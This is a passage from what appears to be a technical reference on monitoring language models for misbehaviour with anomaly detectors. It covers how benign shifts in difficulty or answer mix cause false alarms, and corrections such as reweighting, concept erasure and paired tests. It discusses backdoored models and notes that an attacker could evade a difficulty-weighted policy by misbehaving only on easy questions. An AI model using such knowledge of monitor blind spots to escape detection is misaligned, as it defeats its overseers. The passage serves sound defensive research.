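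In this case, the reweighted threshold is too low and causes extra false alarms, because "true" examples have lower scores and are now weighted too heavily. If the classifier predicted "false" for the anomalies, the threshold would be too high and the detector would miss some of them. With two answers, the equation always has a solution, so the developer gets no warning unless the estimate falls below 0% or above 100%.

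Using the monitored model's own answers as the predictions is risky because misbehavior can change them directly. On SciQ, Bob's wrong "true" answers would count as evidence that more questions have the answer "true." A separate classifier avoids this problem, but it may make more mistakes on hard questions. If it does, a confusion matrix from easy trusted data no longer applies.

### Reweighting for harder questions

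Weights can also correct for covariate shift. Ryan Tibshirani, Foygel Barber, Candès and Ramdas (2019) give the method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. Each calibration example gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{\tilde{p}_0(x)}{p_0(x)}$$

which is how much more common such an example is in normal deployment data than in trusted data. The new example $x^*$ also gets a weight, and the method treats its score as infinite, to allow for the possibility that it is the most extreme normal example. The threshold is the lowest calibration score with at most a share $\alpha$ of the total weight above it. If the weights are exact, the average false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha$, whatever the score and however few the calibration examples.

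Suppose benign scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 on easy questions and 2 on hard ones. If 10% of the trusted questions are hard, the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate is 2.27. If half of the deployment questions are hard, that threshold gives a false alarm rate of 20%. The method gives each hard calibration example a weight of 5 and each easy one a weight of 0.56, which raises the threshold to about 3.28 and restores the 5% rate.

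The 5% is an average of 10% on hard questions and 0.05% on easy ones. The higher threshold also lowers the detection rate. If misbehavior raises scores by 2 points, the rate falls from 96% to 76% on hard questions and from 39% to 10% on easy ones.

Reweighting fails when the trusted data contain no hard questions, because $p_0(x)$ is then zero and the weight is undefined. A few hard examples may not be enough either. Suppose 5 of 1,000 calibration examples are hard, each hard example has a weight of 100, and the calibration weights sum to 1,000. A new hard example then has 100/1,100 = 9% of the total weight. Because this is more than 5%, its threshold is infinite and the detector can never flag a hard question. The guarantee still holds, but only because hard questions never raise an alarm. A finite threshold here requires at least ten hard calibration examples.

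In *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) adapt the method to label shift. Their weights depend on the answer instead of the input, so a developer can estimate them with a confusion matrix. Like Guan and Tibshirani, they run a separate test for each possible answer. The guarantee again requires the distribution of questions within each class to stay the same, and it requires trusted examples of every answer that occurs in deployment.

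In practice, developers have to estimate the weights, usually by training a classifier to distinguish trusted from deployment examples. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tried this with four classifiers that label prompts as harmful or harmless. Leong aimed to keep *coverage*, the share of prompts whose correct label is in the classifier's set of plausible labels, at 90% after a shift. Leong estimated the weights with a logistic regression on the classifiers' internal representations and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10.

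For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated the two groups of prompts perfectly, so every calibration prompt got the same minimum weight of 0.1 and the weighting had almost no effect. On a set of public jailbreak prompts, coverage for one of these classifiers, Llama Guard 3, was 54% without weights and 56% with them. The usual diagnostic, the *effective sample size*, drops when a few examples dominate the weights. It was misleading here because equal weights put it at its maximum of 300, which is normally a good sign.

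Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions before fitting the regression raised Llama Guard's coverage to 88.5%, but at 128 dimensions the weights collapsed again. A control on another classifier suggests that overfitting contributes to the collapse. When Leong randomly split harmless prompts from a single source into two groups, the regression distinguished them with 94% accuracy on its training data but had an AUROC of only 0.53 on held-out data. The coverage figures don't test pure covariate shift because the calibration prompts were all harmless and the shifted ones were all harmful.

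Compression is less likely to help with difficulty shift. If the trusted questions are all easy and the deployment questions are all hard, the two groups may really be separable. Discarding the dimensions that separate them would make the weights moderate, but it would provide no information about how the detector scores hard questions.

Anomalies corrupt these weights as well, because unlabeled deployment data give the ratio $q(x)/p_0(x)$ instead of $\tilde{p}_0(x)/p_0(x)$. In the earlier three-region example, region C held 10% of the trusted examples and 28% of the deployment examples, including 200 anomalies. Suppose examples in C have the highest scores and the target false-alarm rate is 10%. Without weights, the detector flags all of C. With weights, C appears to hold 28% of the normal examples, so the detector flags only the highest-scoring 36% of C. If the anomalies' scores are spread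 evenly within C, the detector catches about 71 of them instead of 200.

### Removing the nuisance from the representation

Instead of moving the threshold, a developer can try to make the score insensitive to a nuisance variable. Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022), in *Red PANDA*, do this for images. Their trusted images all have a label $n$ for the nuisance, such as the camera angle, but no labels for the properties that matter. They train an encoder $f$, which turns each image into a list of numbers, with three objectives:

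1. **Spread out images with the same nuisance value.** They minimize $\log \sum_{n_i = n_j} e^{\text{sim}(f(x_i), f(x_j))}$, where sim measures similarity and the sum covers pairs of images with the same label. This tends to spread each group evenly over the same sphere, so that an image's position doesn't reveal its group.
2. **Keep altered copies together.** They maximize the similarity between the encodings of two versions of the same image, such as a blurred copy and the original.
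3. **Keep everything else.** A second network has to reconstruct the image from $f(x)$ and $n$. Since it receives $n$ separately, the encoding doesn't need to contain the nuisance, but it does need the rest of the image.

The anomaly score of a new image is its distance to the nearest trusted image in the encoding.

To test the method, Cohen and colleagues removed some harmless combinations from the training data, such as a particular car model seen from a particular angle. A good detector should score these new combinations the same as familiar normal images, which would give an AUROC of 0.5 between the two groups. The table compares Red PANDA with DN2, a detector that uses a standard image network without removing the nuisance.

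| Image set and nuisance | New harmless combinations against familiar images: DN2 | Red PANDA | True anomalies against new harmless combinations: DN2 | Red PANDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars3D, camera angle | 0.564 | 0.506 | 0.916 | 0.980 |
| SmallNORB toys, camera angle | 0.819 | 0.581 | 0.768 | 0.943 |
| Edges2Shoes, photo or sketch | 0.631 | 0.711 | 0.455 | 0.719 |

On SmallNORB, Red PANDA greatly reduced the effect of camera angle. On Edges2Shoes, it became better at ranking true anomalies above harmless novelties, but it also scored those novelties higher relative to familiar images than DN2 did. Using it with a single threshold might therefore produce more false alarms.

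Cohen and colleagues expect the method to perform worse when the groups' contents differ greatly, and difficulty shift could easily cause such a difference. If easy trusted questions are nearly all "true" and hard ones nearly all "false," aligning the two groups could map the hard "false" questions onto the easy "true" ones. The method can't be applied to easy questions alone, because they form a single group with no second group to align it to.

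Cao and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need nuisance labels. It trains a detector on altered copies of normal images, then adjusts each test image's features toward the statistics of a random training image. They trained detectors on plain handwritten digits, treating one digit as normal and the rest as anomalies, and tested them on digits with colored backgrounds. The AUROC rose from 0.58 for the detector they built on to 0.71. On plain digits, it fell only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.97. When all the even digits counted as normal, the AUROC on colored backgrounds rose only from 0.52 to 0.59, so the method may help less when normal data contain several classes.

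For a language model, a simpler option is *linear concept erasure*, which removes a property from the activations without retraining the model. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) gives an exact method. It measures how the activations vary with the property, then makes the smallest change that leaves every coordinate uncorrelated with the property. On the data used to fit the change, no linear classifier can then predict the property from the activations better than a constant guess.

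In the two-axis example of label shift, erasing the truth axis would leave only the axis along which misbehavior moves activations. The AUROC would then be about 0.98 for any mix of answers, even where the ranking was reversed before. Finding the truth axis requires examples of both answers, but they could come from another set of questions if the model represents truth the same way there. Mallen and colleagues' probes transferred well from easy to hard questions, which is some evidence that it might.

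Erasure equalizes only the groups' average activations. If activations also vary more on hard questions, a Mahalanobis detector will still score hard questions higher after erasure.

### Using unlabeled deployment data

An offline detector can use unlabeled deployment data to learn where the anomalies are, but benign shift affects offline scores in different ways. The likelihood ratio, the two-Gaussian method described earlier, gives higher scores to examples that are typical of the test data, even if they are typical only because of a benign shift.

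Consider activations with two coordinates. On trusted data, both have mean 0 and variance 1. Harder questions move the first coordinate by 2, misbehavior moves the second by 3, and 5% of the deployment examples are anomalous. If all the deployment questions are harder, the first coordinate contributes

$$2x_1 - 2$$

to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The average hard question gets 2 points from this term whether or not the model misbehaves. Misbehavior adds only about 1.7 points on average, because anomalies are rare and hardly change the test Gaussian. The first term also varies a lot from one hard question to the next, which blurs the ranking.

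The quantum entropy score, which Johnston and colleagues adapted from backdoor detection, relies partly on the direction in which the test data vary most compared with the trusted data. Moving every test example by the same amount does not change their variance, so it does not affect this direction. The table gives approximate AUROCs for the example, with the distance along this direction shown by itself.

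| Score | No benign shift | All questions harder |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Distance along the direction of greatest variance | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Benign shift turns the likelihood ratio from the best of the three into the worst. But the variance-based score loses its advantage if only half of the deployment questions are harder. The mixture of easy and hard questions then gives the first coordinate a variance of 2, while misbehavior gives the second a variance of 1.43. The score would measure difficulty, and its AUROC would be 0.5 if misbehavior were equally common on easy and hard questions. Misbehavior would produce the larger variance only if at least about 13% of the examples were anomalous.

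Results from real models fit this picture in part. For Mistral, the quantum entropy score had a higher AUROC than the likelihood ratio on all nine question sets for which Johnston and colleagues report both, averaged over single layers. The likelihood ratio was within 0.05 of the Mahalanobis distance on eight of these sets. The exception was Population, one of the two sets with an extreme flip in the answers:

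| Score, average over layers | Population | SciQ |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.867 | 0.464 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.746 | 0.465 |
| Quantum entropy | 0.875 | 0.481 |

The likelihood ratio may have rewarded the shift on Population, which would explain the low score there. This evidence is weak because the comparison depends on the run. In EleutherAI's experiments, the Mahalanobis distance averaged only 0.635 on the same set. On SciQ, all three scores averaged slightly below chance, and the unlabeled test data made little difference.

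### Requiring a second sign of harm

Another way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only if one test detects a shift and another detects harm. Nguyen and colleagues tried this with a model that makes predictions from tables. Their first test briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a batch of new inputs while still giving correct answers on a labeled set of familiar examples. If the batch resembles the familiar data, the two goals conflict and the loss on the labeled examples stays high. An unusually low loss is therefore a sign of a shift.

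This test responds to many harmless changes. When Nguyen and colleagues altered only the mix of classes, accuracy hardly changed, but the test distinguished the altered batches with an AUROC of at least 0.92 on seven of ten data sets. They therefore added a second test, which measures how far the model's confidence drops below its level on familiar data. Because an alarm now requires both tests, the second can only remove alarms, including false ones.

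They call a shift harmful if accuracy falls by more than chance would explain. On seven data sets with benign shifts, the average share of batches without an alarm rose from 0.50 to 0.83. On eight with harmful shifts, the average detection rate fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. Some individual results were:

| Data set | Kind of shift | Correct decisions, shift test | Confidence test | Both required |
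|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes readmission | Benign | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Credit default | Benign | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Bank marketing | Benign | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue images) | Harmful | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| UCI heart disease | Harmful | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.29 |
| PACS (photos and drawings) | Harmful | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Combining the confidence test with the shift test works less well than it appears to. The confidence test alone detected 97% of the harmful batches on average and raised no alarm on 76% of the benign ones. Requiring the shift test as well raised the share of benign batches with no alarm to 83% but lowered detection to 77%, mostly because the shift test missed many harmful batches from PACS and the heart disease data.

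A drop in confidence is also a poor sign of misbehavior. A well-behaved model becomes less confident on hard questions, so benign difficulty shift could trigger both tests. A model that misbehaves confidently on familiar-looking inputs would trigger neither. Nguyen and colleagues show how little can be detected from unlabeled inputs in such a case. They kept the inputs fixed and changed which answers were correct, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 points. On nine of ten data sets, this changed the AUROC of their shift test by at most 0.03.

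The principle could still work with a second test that responds to misbehavior. Suppose hard questions raise the first test's false-alarm rate to 26%, as in the earlier example, and the second test flags 5% of normal hard examples and 80% of anomalies. If the tests err independently, requiring both to flag an example gives a false-alarm rate of 1.3% and reduces detection from 91% to 73%. If both tests respond to difficulty, many of their false alarms will be on the same questions, and the combined rate could be as high as 5%.

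### Comparing mechanisms instead of activations

A detector that compared mechanisms directly might not need correction for benign shift. Lyons Keenan and colleagues aim for this by perturbing the model's weights. If two examples depend on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together as the weights change. The loss measures how well the perturbed model predicts the original model's output, so the method does not require the correct answer.

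Their *class-clustered* score is the most relevant to label shift. It averages a new example's correlation with the trusted examples in each class and takes the highest average:

$$\text{score}(x) = \max_c \frac{1}{|T_c|} \sum_{z \in T_c} \text{Corr}(\ell_x, \ell_z)$$

Here $T_c$ is the set of trusted examples in class $c$, and $\ell_x$ is the list of losses on $x$. Unlike the other scores in this reference, this one is high when the example looks normal.

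Suppose 90% of the trusted answers are "true," and normal examples have a correlation of 0.8 with trusted examples of their own class and 0.1 with those of the other class. A normal "false" example then has an average correlation of only 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.17 with the whole trusted set, so an anomalous example with a correlation of 0.3 with both classes would look more normal. The class-clustered scores are 0.8 for the normal example and 0.3 for the anomalous one, which is the right order for any mix of trusted answers that includes some "false" ones. Without any, the normal example would score only 0.1.

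The method worked very well on backdoored language models. When the trigger was a biography identifying the user as a software engineer, the mean correlation gave an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. On quirky addition, an offline version separated Alice's examples from Bob's perfectly. But neither result used the class-clustered score, and the quirky addition test had no shift in difficulty.

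The paper's closest test of benign shift was an experiment on an image classifier, with random noise added to the trusted images but not to the test images, so that normal test images differed from trusted ones. With the most noise, the AUROC of the class-clustered score fell from 0.997 to 0.717, while that of the mean correlation stayed at about 0.98. The class-clustered score, which should handle label shift best, was the most fragile under this other shift. The paper reports no false-alarm rates for this test, and noisy images are a poor substitute for harder questions.

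There is also a theoretical reason to expect false alarms. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must rely mainly on weight changes that hardly affect the trusted examples, because otherwise it would disrupt normal behavior. The same may be true of a legitimate skill that the trusted examples don't use. In the earlier example where the trusted data contain only small sums, the weights for adding large numbers might hardly affect the trusted examples. An honest answer to a large sum could then have a low correlation with all the trusted examples, just as a backdoored answer would.

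The method is slow, taking about 26 seconds per example for Llama 3.1 8B on one high-end processor. Its developers suggest running a fast activation detector first and checking only the examples it flags. This again requires two tests to agree, and it would reduce false alarms on hard questions only if the mechanism test did not flag the honest answers.

### Overcorrection

The main objection to all these adjustments is that they can remove evidence of misbehavior along with the nuisance. Cohen and colleagues assume that the nuisance never affects whether an example is anomalous. This assumption is reasonable for camera angle but may be false for difficulty, because a model might misbehave mainly on questions where people cannot check its work.

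Erasing difficulty from the activations can weaken a detector even if misbehavior and difficulty are different properties. Suppose misbehavior moves activations by 3 standard deviations in a direction 30 degrees away from the difficulty direction. Erasing the difficulty direction leaves 3 × sin 30° = 1.5 standard deviations of this movement, which lowers the AUROC of the best linear score from 0.98 to 0.86. If the two directions were the same, erasure would remove all of the movement.

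Adjusting the threshold with trusted hard examples is safer than adjusting it with unlabeled deployment data. With trusted examples, the detector compares each hard question with other hard questions on which the model behaved well, so any further effect of misbehavior still counts as anomalous. Unlabeled data may contain misbehavior, which the detector may then treat as a normal feature of hard questions.

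But even a correct adjustment for difficulty discards useful information if misbehavior is more common on hard questions. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 questions are hard, and the model misbehaves on 200 of the hard questions and 8 of the easy ones. At each level of difficulty, misbehavior raises scores by 2 standard deviations. The developer can tolerate about 490 false alarms and has to decide where to spend them:

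| Policy | False alarms | Anomalies caught, of 208 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% false-alarm rate on easy and hard questions | 490 | 133 |
| 27% on hard questions, no alarms on easy ones | 490 | 184 |

The first policy treats difficulty as irrelevant. The second catches 51 more anomalies with the same number of false alarms because it uses difficulty to decide where to look for anomalies, while still comparing hard questions only with other hard questions.

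The second policy depends on knowing where misbehavior is common, and developers usually don't know this. If the model misbehaved equally often on easy and hard questions, the second policy would catch only about 38 of the 208 anomalies, while the first would still catch 133. An attacker could also evade the second policy by confining misbehavior to easy questions, which could never raise an alarm. A developer could compromise by keeping some alarms on easy questions and recording difficulty separately from the adjusted score, so that reviewers can change the balance as they find real cases of misbehavior.
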